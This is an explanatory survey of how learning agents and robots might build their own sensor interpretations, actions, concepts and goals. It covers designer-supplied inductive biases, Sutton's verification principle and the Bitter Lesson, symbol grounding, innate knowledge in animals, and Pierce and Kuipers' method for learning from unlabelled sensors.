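# Agents that form their own representations and goals from sensor signals and the consequences of their actions

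## What do designers normally supply to a learning agent?

A learning agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that receives signals from a world, acts on that world, and changes how it acts based on the results. Examples include robots that learn to walk and programs that learn to play video games. In nearly every such system, designers decide in advance which things the agent will tell apart, what actions it can take, and what counts as doing well.

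For several decades, a scattered group of researchers has tried to reduce what designers supply. They draw on developmental robotics, which models robot learning on infant development; reinforcement learning, which studies learning from reward; and enactive cognitive science, which holds that living things make sense of a world by acting in it. They want an agent to work out its own description of the world, its own skills and eventually its own goals, starting from sensor signals and the effects of its actions. How far they have got depends a good deal on what counts as supplied, so this section first goes through the parts of an ordinary agent.

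### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each time step, the agent sends out an action, such as a motor command. The world changes, partly because of the action. The agent then receives an observation, the raw signal from its sensors at that moment, and a reward, a single number. Over many thousands of steps, a learning rule adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward.

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write Aₜ for the action at step t, and Oₜ₊₁ and Rₜ₊₁ for the observation and reward that follow it. All the observations so far make up the history, Hₜ. The policy, π(Aₜ | Hₜ), is the agent's rule for acting: given the history, it assigns a probability to each available action. Learning should make the return large, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

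Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A designer usually chooses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far into the future rewards influence the agent's behaviour. A reward of 10 that arrives 21 steps from now adds about 1.2 to the return if γ is 0.9 and about 8.2 if γ is 0.99.

The history soon becomes too large to use directly, since even a 320 by 240 pixel colour camera delivers 230,400 numbers per image. The policy therefore uses a summary, Sₜ = f(Hₜ). This summary is the agent's representation, the internal description it computes from its observations and uses to predict and to choose actions. The things and properties that the description distinguishes, such as cubes, distances and colours, form its ontology. A designer can write f by hand or let the agent learn it.

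*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. "The cube is in the bin" is a goal because many world states satisfy it, whatever the room temperature, and the agent can compare the result of its action with what it was trying to achieve. A reward alone does not give the agent a goal in this sense, because there is no point at which "more reward" is achieved. The definition also excludes a sunny day, since the agent cannot bring one about. Goals also differ from purpose, which is what the people who build or use the agent want from it. If a robot's owner wants a tidy kitchen, the reward is somebody's attempt to express that purpose as a number.

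The last term to define is inductive bias. Suppose an arm pushes a red cube five times one morning, and the cube slides each time. The data fit equally well with the rules that pushed things slide, that red things slide, and that things slide before noon. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the data. A learner without any such basis cannot generalise at all, so a designer has to supply at least some bias.

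### One robot arm, built three ways

A designer mainly supplies a learning agent with three things: concepts, which are the variables that describe the world; an action repertoire, which is the set of behaviours the agent can choose from; and goals, or a reward that stands in for them. An example of such an agent is a robot arm at a table with a cube, a tomato can, a mustard bottle and a bin.

In the version where the designer supplies the most, the arm's agent observes a short list giving the name and position of each object on the table. It has two commands, "pick" and "place", and it earns +1 for each object that ends up in the bin. This leaves little to learn except that picking has to come before placing and that putting objects in the bin earns a reward. Software that somebody else wrote handles the difficult parts of the job. A vision program finds the can in an image, and a motion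 program turns "pick" into a long series of joint movements. The designer also supplies the arm and gripper, the learning rule, the table, and a person or script that puts everything back after each attempt.

If the designer removes the list and the two commands but keeps the tidying reward, the agent receives camera images and its own joint angles, and it sends out a target angle for each joint. No input corresponds to "can". Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting chicken-and-egg problem in *REAL-X*: the agent has to move the objects to learn what they are, but it has to know where they are to move them on purpose. An arm that moves its joints at random rarely touches anything. The designer still provides the body, the learning rule and the table. The reward also brings back the designer's concepts, because a can in a bin has to be identified by a sensor, from a simulator's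 records or by a person watching before the agent can be rewarded.

Real robots that learn from pixels tend to get more help than that. In *DayDreamer* (2022) an industrial arm learned to move balls from one bin to another using camera images and readings from its own joints and gripper, and reached 2.5 objects a minute within eight hours. The agent never commanded a joint, though. It chose small steps of the gripper along three axes, could move vertically only while holding something, and had a gripper that opened automatically above the correct bin. It earned +1 for a grasp, −1 for letting go in the same bin and +10 for letting go in the other one. For a second, cheaper arm the researchers tied the object to the gripper with a string, so that it would get stuck in corners less often. (The agent learned to pull the object out of corners with the string.)

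Designers often process even the pixels before the agent receives them. Hessel and colleagues report that designers of most agents for Atari video games shrink the picture from 210 by 160 to 84 by 84 pixels, turn it grey, stack the last four frames together, repeat each action a fixed number of times, and clip rewards to between −1 and 1. Clipping can change the objective. If every non-zero reward is larger than 1, the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. Hessel and colleagues replaced these fixed choices with components that adapt during learning, and performance across 57 games stayed competitive.

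In the barest version of the arm, the agent gets uninterpreted signals and no task, not even tidying. It receives a long row of numbers and sends out a short one. It isn't told which inputs come from the camera and which from the joints, or which output bends the elbow. A lesson of the online IDEAL Course, *Agent and robot design according to the embodied paradigm*, contrasts two ways of designing the input. Usually the input is an observation that depends only on the world's state, o = f(s), as if it were a picture of that state. In the alternative, the input is the result of an experiment e that the agent has just performed, r = f(e, s), so the same table can yield different inputs depending on what the agent tried. For example, when a touch sensor reads zero after the gripper has closed, that reading is the result of closing the gripper there.

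A good deal of supply survives in this version too:

- the body, including how many joints it has, where the camera points and how far each output can move a motor;
- the learning rule, with its memory, its speed of learning and some way of getting the arm to move before it has learned anything;
- the environment, with a table within reach and objects light enough to push;
- some criterion for preferring one experience to another.

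Even when there is no outside task, designers commonly supply the criterion of success by writing a formula that computes a reward from the agent's own learning or experience, such as how fast its predictions improve. This kind of reward is called intrinsic motivation. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys such methods and concludes that full autonomy, in which standards of success arise from the agent's own organisation, has not yet been achieved.

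### Taking away one kind of supply at a time

Designers can withhold concepts, actions and goals independently of one another. Cartoni and colleagues varied two of these in a simulated kitchen scene with an arm, a camera and a table. Their agent first spent about 21 simulated hours at the table without tasks or rewards. In each of the 50 tests that followed, it saw a target arrangement and had 50 seconds to reproduce it. With a single object, a perfect placement scores 1 and an object left 10 centimetres off scores 0.25.

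Given the object's position and a ready-made sweeping motion, the agent scored 0.216, against 0.021 for random actions. When camera images replaced the position, it scored 0.222. When joint control also replaced the sweeping motion, the score fell to 0.139, against 0.038 for random actions. Removing the supplied position therefore did not lower the score, but removing the supplied motion as well lowered it by more than a third. None of these three conditions combined object positions with joint control, so the effect of removing the motion alone is unknown. The results also come from one object in one simulator, and even the best scores are low in absolute terms. With two objects, images and the sweeping motion, the agent scored 0.095, against 0.060 for random actions.

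To handle images, Cartoni and colleagues added a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers. They also added a filter that deletes whatever stays the same from picture to picture, reasoning that the robot should focus on what it can change. In effect, they replaced the object positions in the observation with an assumption, built into the learning rule, that things that move matter. Every action also lasted 1,000 simulation steps and began and ended with the arm pointing straight up.

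Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, removed the goal but kept nearly everything else that designers normally supply. They put a coding assistant, a language-model program that normally writes software, in charge of a simulated body on an island, and left thirteen copies there for thirty hours each with no task or reward. The agents built towers, spelled out a name in cubes and set up bowling pins, among other things. Each one still received the world as a text list of named objects and acted through six ready-made commands. A file in its workspace described it as curious and easily bored, though five additional runs omitted the file. The language model also came with knowledge from human writing, including knowledge of bowling.

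Designers can also have other people or another model supply the goals. In *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026), a robot arm's controller turns camera images and joint angles into joint targets, much like the camera version of the example. Its goals come from people who steered the arm through each task 40 times. The arms in *SOLE-R1* (2026) learn without a hand-written reward because a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, scores their attempts.

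| System | Concepts | Actions | Goal or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloos and colleagues | Named objects with position, shape and colour | Six commands, including Pickup and Place | None; a file describes the agent as curious |
| *DayDreamer*, industrial arm | Pixels, joint and gripper readings | Gripper steps along three axes, open or close | +1, −1 and +10 for set events |
| *SOLE-R1* | Pixels | Small offsets of the gripper's position | Scores from a vision-language model |
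| Cartoni and colleagues, hardest condition | Pixels | Joint angles | None while learning |

Each column is a matter of degree. The input can range from a named object, such as a can, through coordinates, cropped images and raw images, to unlabelled numbers. An agent that chooses joint angles still relies on a controller that someone wrote to turn those angles into motor current. Calling an agent "autonomous" is therefore not very informative without saying where it stands in each column.

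### Where the idea came from

Turing (1950) could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate about sixty people working for fifty years might produce a machine able to pass for a person in conversation. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, hoping that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again, selecting better designs as natural selection does in animals.

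How much to build in was already an open question for Turing, who thought the child machine could be as simple as possible or could include a complete system of logical inference. He also wanted a channel for language, because a pupil that receives only rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than the number of them. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, whose own terms may well differ from those a person would use to describe it.

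The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described how this kind of learning happens in real children. According to Johnston's summary in *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), infants start with reflexes and build them into schemas, which are repeatable patterns of action. An infant who can grasp a rattle tries the same grasp on a ball. Piaget used the term assimilation for fitting new experience into an old schema in this way. If the ball is too big for one hand, the schema has to change, which he called accommodation. Through this process, infants learn in their first two years that hidden objects still exist, among other things. Johnston also quotes Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, who predicted in 1999 that his field would spend the coming decades on how machines could construct their own features in this way. Judging by the robots above, he was about half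 right, since learning features from pixels has become routine but people still write many of the rewards.

In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Weng, McClelland and colleagues wrote that an engineer ordinarily starts from a task, designs a representation for it, and writes a program around that representation, so that machine learning only tunes the representation's parameters. They proposed that engineers instead design a body suited to its surroundings and a general "developmental program", switch the robot on, and raise it. The programmer would not know what tasks the robot's later owners might teach it, so the program would have to generate representations for those tasks itself. Their prototype, SAIL, could find its way along corridors after people had pushed it through similar ones. It also explored by itself some of the time, while a human "robot-sitter"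 pressed a "good" or a "bad" button.

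## Why supply less, and how much must remain?

An agent usually works sooner when people supply its concepts, actions and goals, but researchers have given four main reasons to supply less: designers cannot foresee everything a robot will meet; a system cannot maintain knowledge it cannot check; methods that rely on computation and experience have tended to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge; and symbols that people put into a machine may mean nothing to it. Most of these reasons apply much more to facts and concepts than to goals.

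### Nobody can list every object in a home

In *Five Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, Stoytchev (2006) makes the practical case for supplying less, using the example of a household robot that has to handle any object it finds in a home. No designer can predict how many objects the robot will meet over its working life or how people will use them, and the programming required grows very quickly as the tasks get more complex. Programmers also write hidden assumptions into their code, such as that every cup stands upright. When an assumption fails, the robot behaves strangely and cannot find out why, because its program doesn't mark the assumption as something to test. Stoytchev concludes that the robot itself has to test everything it learns.

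But a designer can leave out the list of objects and still supply a great deal. Objects in every home are solid, fall when dropped and mostly stay where people left them, and a designer can rely on this without knowing which objects the robot will meet. Since Stoytchev wrote, engineers have also avoided the list by connecting robots to networks trained on very large collections of text and images. These robots don't have to form their own concepts, which still come from the people who wrote the text and took the pictures. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) review such robots in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* and find their representations much more flexible than handcrafted rules.

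This weakens Stoytchev's point about unforeseen objects more than his point about hidden assumptions. A trained network also relies on assumptions that nobody wrote down, and a robot that uses such a network still needs a way to detect when the network is wrong.

### Knowledge that an agent can check

Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, turned that need into a general rule, the verification principle. An AI system, he wrote, can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it is able to check that knowledge without outside help. His argument runs roughly like this:

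1. Any large body of knowledge contains errors, and its parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Either people or the system itself must find and correct the errors.
3. People can monitor and understand only a limited amount.
4. So a system that depends on people for its corrections will stay small or become unreliable.

Early chess programs followed rules about which kinds of move to make in which kinds of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interfered with each other and the programs needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead checked each possible move by searching through the moves that could follow. But it could not check its formula for scoring positions, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring formula.

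In a companion note, Sutton (2001) applies the idea to a robot that recognises chairs. A visual chair detector connects "chair" to camera signals, but people still have to point out its mistakes. If the robot also has a routine for trying to sit, and a way to measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector on its own. The detector then comes to identify things the robot can sit on, which may include a low wall and exclude a doll's chair. Sutton accepts that such an agent's representations may differ from other agents'. He contrasts this approach with CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, in which people have to agree on the categories and keep the entries correct.

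Stoytchev derives most of developmental robotics from this principle. Checking requires acting, so the agent needs a body. What it can check depends on its body and past experience, so two robots with identical programs may represent the same object differently. Checks also have to end somewhere, or each would need another check. Stoytchev ends them at action-outcome pairs that the robot can repeat several times in the same context.

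A serious objection is that checking a claim can take far more work than making it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* by Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population. Most of what people know is second-hand for this reason. Stoytchev answers with the philosopher A. J. Ayer's distinction between strong and weak verification. Strong verification means carrying out the test, while weak verification means only having the senses and abilities that the test requires. A blind person can verify "this object is soft" in both ways, but cannot verify "this object is red" in either.

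This lets an agent learn from books without breaking the principle, but the principle loses much of its appeal. A robot that reads that bleach ruins wool and never tests it, though it could, will not catch a misprint. The argument therefore works better as a prediction about which knowledge will stay reliable than as a rule about what an agent should know. Stoytchev's stricter motto, "No verification, No learning", would rule out too much of what an agent can learn from books.

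The principle also doesn't specify who supplies the test. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), thinks verifiability best predicts which tasks a neural network can learn to do well. The network needs to be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for each one. But in Karpathy's description, people specify the objective. In Sutton's chair example, too, somebody has to define success at sitting, unless the robot already has some reason to sit down. An agent that can check its own knowledge has a clear advantage, even if people choose what it checks for.

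### Computation, a big world and the limits of human data

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a breakthrough then comes from a method that uses more computation for search or learning. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper, while a researcher's knowledge does not grow nearly as fast. He concludes that designers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture" the complexity of space,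 objects and other agents, rather than ideas about them.

Sutton's own example from computer vision doesn't quite fit this conclusion, since he notes that successful vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which amounts to a spatial assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. People also gave the game programs the legal moves and the definition of winning. The history is good evidence against writing strategies and features by hand, but it provides hardly any evidence about agents that choose their own goals.

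It is also unclear which current systems the lesson favours. Language models seem to be an example of it, since they learn by a general method with enormous computation, but Sutton disagrees. According to the interviewer's summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton holds that these models cannot learn on the job, so a new design will be needed even with more scale. The interviewer thinks they might serve as a foundation for learning from experience. Both positions are compatible with the history of chess and speech recognition.

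Another reason to keep learning is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), such an agent therefore cannot represent the best policy and has to approximate it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) adds that an agent is part of the world it is modelling, so an exact model would have to contain a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. If that is right, no fixed ontology will be adequate everywhere, whether a designer wrote it or the agent learned it earlier, and the agent should keep changing its description to suit the part of the world it is in.

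*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. It treats the world as an unbounded computation, such as the Game of Life, a grid in which the state of each cell depends on its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite pattern inside that computation, so the world has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes. The paper defines an objective, interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. An agent that pursues interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning.

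The proof depends on that objective, however. An agent whose only job is to keep a room at 20 degrees may stop learning early. Lewandowski and colleagues also found it hard to build an agent that meets their objective. They measured interactivity as the drop in prediction error from continuing to learn, and ordinary deep networks did not sustain it well. Deep linear networks, which are simpler, sustained more of it as they grew.

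*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The second hypothesis is that large networks trained on different kinds of data converge on similar representations because the same reality produced all the data. If so, an agent might learn a good enough model in advance and then act in a new place without learning there. This is a strong objection to the claim that every agent must work out its own concepts, but a weaker one to continual learning, since even a very good general model would not include where a particular family keeps its mustard.

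Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the human data capable of improving a strong agent is running out, and that it doesn't contain new theorems or inventions anyway. Human judges also limit the agent, because if an expert scores its plans before anyone has tried them, it cannot learn a better plan that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world would correct it. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act, with rewards based on measurable consequences.

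Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof shows how far an agent can go beyond its human data, but it still depended on people for the starting proofs, the formal language and the checker.

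Silver and Sutton also keep human goals in their proposal. A user might ask an agent to improve their fitness, and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. The agent would discover its own methods for reaching the user's goal.

### Do supplied symbols mean anything to the agent?

The remaining argument is about meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a computer's symbols could be intrinsic to the computer, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the learner never connects any of them to a horse or a cup. The argument is that definitions relate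 symbols only to other symbols, while meaning requires some connection to things in the world, so a system that only rearranges symbols has no meanings except those its users read into it.

Harnad proposed connecting symbols to two kinds of non-symbolic representation. One kind resembles the sensory signals that an object produces, and the other picks out the features that stay constant across a category. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he was criticising only symbolic AI and thought that combining it with neural networks could solve the grounding problem. On this account, a camera and a well-trained classifier might provide much of the grounding, and the agent does not need to choose its own goals.

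Enactive cognitive science adds further requirements. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, which Sutton wrote with Banafsheh Rafiee, treats perception as mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensor signals change when the agent acts. Turning the head, for example, changes the timing and loudness of a sound at each ear, which helps a listener locate it. What an agent perceives also depends on what its body can do and what matters to its continued existence. If meaning comes from an agent's body and needs, a designer cannot supply it directly, because the designer's body and needs are different.

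The paper illustrates this with a traffic light. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that red follows yellow, but when the light breaks, it has no experience of stopping traffic or finding the fault. But a system could also learn from records of people dealing with broken lights, which weakens the example. Rafiee and Sutton consider reinforcement learning closer to the enactive view than most AI, since its agents gather their own data and judge actions by their consequences. They find it lacking, though, because the reward comes from outside and designers treat the body as an implementation detail. They leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as having a body, and whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills in practice. Until somebody answers those questions, it will be hard to test whether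 an enactive agent does better.

Hoffmann and Patni make the case more concretely, calling many robots that run on large models "weakly embodied". One model they discuss learned from a dataset covering 22 kinds of robot. It receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. Each number can take one of 256 values. Neither the inputs nor the outputs represent the robot's joints or the forces when it touches something, and the model sends commands only three to ten times a second. Training on many robots together improved performance, but Hoffmann and Patni argue that the more a model represents the details of each body, the less different robots can learn from each other.

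They also recall a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in darkness except for their time in an apparatus. One kitten of each pair walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a small carriage, so both received similar visual stimulation. Afterwards only the kittens that had walked could place their paws by sight, avoid an apparent drop and blink at an approaching object. Hoffmann and Patni compare the carried kitten to a robot that learns from recordings of people steering it.

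The most direct objection to this argument comes from *Glamour muscles* (Beaulieu and Kriegman, 2023), which contends that having a body merely changes which data a learner receives. A program without a body could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough dataset of the right kind, though collecting it might take great effort. The kitten experiment is compatible with this view because the carried kitten lacked data as well as control: its own movements did not produce what it saw. Hoffmann and Patni acknowledge that robot recordings can include the motor commands that the carried kitten never had. But a robot learning from recordings still cannot choose the next action to try, which they expect to make learning inefficient. Beaulieu and Kriegman accept that choosing actions may speed up learning. The remaining disagreement is over whether it also makes possible concepts that no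 dataset could provide, which the kitten experiment cannot settle.

Beaulieu and Kriegman nevertheless want a more demanding kind of embodiment. The designers of ordinary robots fix what counts as an input and an action, so a light sensor never turns into a smoke detector. Living things grow new sensors when it helps them survive. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask achieved something similar around 1958 by growing metal circuits in a solution. He supplied energy only to circuits whose output showed some sensitivity to sound, and they became sensitive to vibration although nobody had designed a microphone. Pask still chose to reward sensitivity to sound.

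One philosophical objection is that designers must supply some meaning. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) argues that if thinking consists of manipulating meaningful symbols, as supporters of a "language of thought" believe, an agent would need such symbols before it could think at all. It could not acquire its first ones by thinking, so some meanings would have to be innate. Enactivists can avoid this conclusion by denying that thinking is symbol manipulation.

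The symbol grounding problem can also be posed in a way that no machine could solve. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) finds the traditional version unsatisfactory because it assumes from the start that a computer only follows formal rules and that formal rules never produce meaning. For someone building a robot, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the agent can connect its representations to its own signals and notice when the connection is wrong. This is close to what Sutton meant by verification.

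### Why a learner with no preferences cannot generalise

These arguments don't show that designers can supply nothing. The example of the red cube that slid every morning suggested that a learner needs some inductive bias, and counting the possible rules shows how little it can learn without any. Suppose every object on the robot arm's table is red or blue and large or small, and each of these four kinds either slides when the arm pushes it or stays put. There are then 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The arm finds that large red objects slide, small red ones stay put and large blue ones slide, which rules out 14 of them. Both remaining rules fit everything the arm has tried, but one predicts that small blue objects will slide and the other that they will stay put.

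More data of the same sort doesn't help. If the arm has tested m of N kinds of object, 2^(N−m) rules still fit the results, and exactly half of them predict that any given untested kind will slide. A learner that treats all the rules as equally likely can therefore predict an untested kind no better than a coin toss, even after testing 999 kinds out of 1,000. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that, averaged over every possible world, no learning method predicts untested cases better than any other. Zador (2019) concludes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that no completely general-purpose learning algorithm can exist.

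He also gives a numerical example. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a polynomial of degree four can fit the same numbers and continue with 42. One such curve is

f(x) = 2x + (4/3)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4).

The second part is zero for the first four terms and adds 32 to the fifth. The data cannot rule this curve out. People reject it because they prefer simpler curves.

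Even a weak preference like this can be enough. If the arm's agent prefers rules that use only one property, the three observations leave one candidate, that large things slide. The agent then predicts that small blue objects will not slide, though nobody told it that size matters. The theorem therefore does not show that designers must supply human concepts, and averaging over all possible worlds is a strange standard for an agent that lives in only one. But the preference works here because the agent already describes objects by colour and size. If it received camera pixels instead, it would first have to find those properties, and a related impossibility result shows that such factors cannot be recovered from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

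### What animals inherit

Zador uses animals to argue that successful learners start with a great deal built in. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without practice. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of a related species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He compares two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One performs at 98 per cent of the adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. The first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month and it reproduces sooner. Learning is useful when conditions change within a lifetime or when it leads to better adult performance. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

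This is the best evidence against starting from a blank slate, but the genome does not seem to contain a detailed description of the world either. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome can carry about 10⁹ bits, while listing the connections of the cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. Zador gives the example of rats' place cells, which become active when the animal is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate. But which cell responds to which spot depends on experience and changes in every new environment.

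In 2005 the philosopher Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell discussed a related contrast with robots in mind. The young of precocial species can do a lot almost immediately, while those of altricial species, including humans and crows, start out helpless. Sloman and Chappell argued that helpless young inherit elaborate mechanisms for acquiring competence by exploring, so they don't inherit less than precocial young. These mechanisms can produce skills that evolution never had the opportunity to select. A robot could combine both kinds of inheritance.

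*The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016) models how an animal can learn sequences of actions. A signal that has come to predict a reward starts to act as a reward itself, so learning works backwards from the food to the steps that lead to it. Combined with genetic predispositions, this can produce optimal behaviour without any more sophisticated reasoning.

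Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much a compact inheritance can help an artificial network. They alternated between training a large network to recognise handwritten digits and training a much smaller one to generate the large network's connections. The small network had about 2,000 parameters and the large one about 600,000, a 322-fold compression. A freshly generated network recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training, compared with 10 per cent for a random network and about 98 per cent after full training. But the generated network learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than a random network did.

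With a larger network and colour photographs, the inherited connections again gave a head start but did not speed up later learning. The researchers then moved parts of that network to a new problem, recognising house numbers. Inheriting the first two layers, which usually respond to simple visual patterns, improved performance, while inheriting the last two, which are closest to the original categories, made it worse than starting from nothing. These are image-recognition networks, not agents, but the result suggests that the kind of thing a learner inherits matters more than the amount.

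### Supplying content and supplying ways of learning

However much a designer takes away, the agent still needs a body (or at least channels for signals and actions), a learning rule, and a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. It may later modify all three, but it must start with a version of each.

Beyond that minimum, designers can supply content or ways of learning. Content describes the world the agent will meet, such as the facts that there are three objects on the table, that cans roll, and that the bin is on the left. A way of learning is a procedure for forming and revising such descriptions, such as repeating an action before trusting its result, preferring rules with few properties, or treating things that move together as one object. The arguments about unforeseen objects, verification and computation are mostly reasons not to supply content, especially content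 that the agent cannot correct. The evidence from animals mostly supports supplying better ways of learning, though colts and spiders clearly also inherit a lot of content.

The distinction between facts and ways of learning is not always sharp. Convolution is a way of learning, but it builds in an assumption about space. Similarly, a robot that learns by treating things that move together as one object will mistake a shadow for part of the object that casts it. Ways of learning can also be harder for an agent to correct than facts. If a designer gives the arm the wrong weight for the tomato can, the arm can discover the mistake by lifting the can. But the filter in Cartoni and colleagues' simulated kitchen deleted whatever stayed the same from picture to picture, so an agent that saw only the filtered pictures could not discover from them that the table was missing.

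## How can an agent discover what its sensors and motors do?

An agent that starts from uninterpreted signals, like the barest version of the robot arm, has to learn what its sensors and motors do before it can form a concept of a can. Most methods for learning this use the fact that sensors close together on a body tend to give similar readings. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, used this fact to have a simulated robot build a simple map of a room from unlabelled numbers.

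### A simulated robot with 29 unlabelled sensors

The robot is a point that moves around a 6-by-4-metre room with some walls and obstacles. It has 29 sensors, each giving a number between 0 and 1. The first 24 measure the distance to the nearest object in 24 directions, up to one metre, except for one that is broken and always reads 0.2. Another measures the battery voltage, and the last four form a compass. Two motor signals set the speeds of the left and right treads, as on a tank. The agent knows only that 29 numbers come in, that two go out, and that nothing changes while both outputs are zero.

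It starts by choosing a random motor command, holding it for a second, and choosing another. After five minutes it has 3,000 sets of readings, and it compares every pair of sensors in two ways. One measure is the average difference between their readings at the same moment:

d₁(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

If one sensor reads 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 while another reads 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so d₁ is 0.1. The other measure compares how often each sensor gives each value, regardless of when. For example, it separates a touch sensor that reads only 0 or 1 from a light sensor that can read anything in between. The agent counts two sensors as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them is less than twice the distance from each one to its own nearest neighbour.

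Distance sensors on opposite sides of the robot fail this test because they face different walls. The agent therefore also groups sensors that are linked by a chain of similar neighbours. If sensor 0 resembles sensor 2 and sensor 2 resembles sensor 4, all three go in the same group. This puts all 23 working distance sensors into one group and leaves the broken sensor, the battery sensor and the four compass sensors each on their own.

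Next, the agent works out how the 23 sensors are arranged by looking for positions where the distance between each pair matches d₁. An exact match can require 22 dimensions. A statistical method called metric scaling ranks the dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for, and the agent keeps only those before the largest drop, which here are the first two. After some adjustment, the sensors form a ring with a gap where the broken one belongs. The same procedure recovered a 5 by 5 grid of light sensors for a second simulated robot, a small camera that slides over a photograph.

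Once the agent has a layout of its sensors, it can measure motion. If a low reading passes from one sensor to its clockwise neighbour, something has moved clockwise around the ring. The agent tries a range of motor commands (32 are enough for two motors), repeating each in many places over 20 minutes. It then averages the motion at every sensor for each command, which gives each command its own pattern of motion across the ring.

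Principal component analysis reduces these patterns to a few basic ones that can reproduce the rest when added together in different amounts. The four most important had standard deviations of 1.61, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.15. To a person, the first looks like turning and the second like driving forward. The agent then searches for motor commands that produce a basic pattern directly. It finds (−0.66, 0.74), which turns the robot by running its treads in opposite directions, and (0.74, 0.68), which drives it forward by running them together. No command produces the remaining patterns, so the agent can conclude that the robot moves in two ways. It could not have concluded this from the standard deviations alone, since 0.27 is not much smaller than 0.35.

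From then on the agent controls turning and advancing instead of two treads. A robot whose motor signals set the turning speed and forward speed directly ended up with the same two controls, because the agent defines its actions by how they change its sensors, regardless of how the motors produce those changes.

### From two actions to a map

To reach a particular place, the agent needs a quantity it can control. It generates candidates by applying general operations to its readings, such as taking the smallest value in a group, and tests whether its two actions change each candidate predictably. The only kind that passed was a reading in the ring that is lower than its neighbours' readings. A person would recognise this as the distance to a nearby wall. Turning leaves it unchanged. Advancing lowers it when the wall is ahead, raises it when the wall is behind, and keeps it roughly constant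 when the wall is directly to one side.

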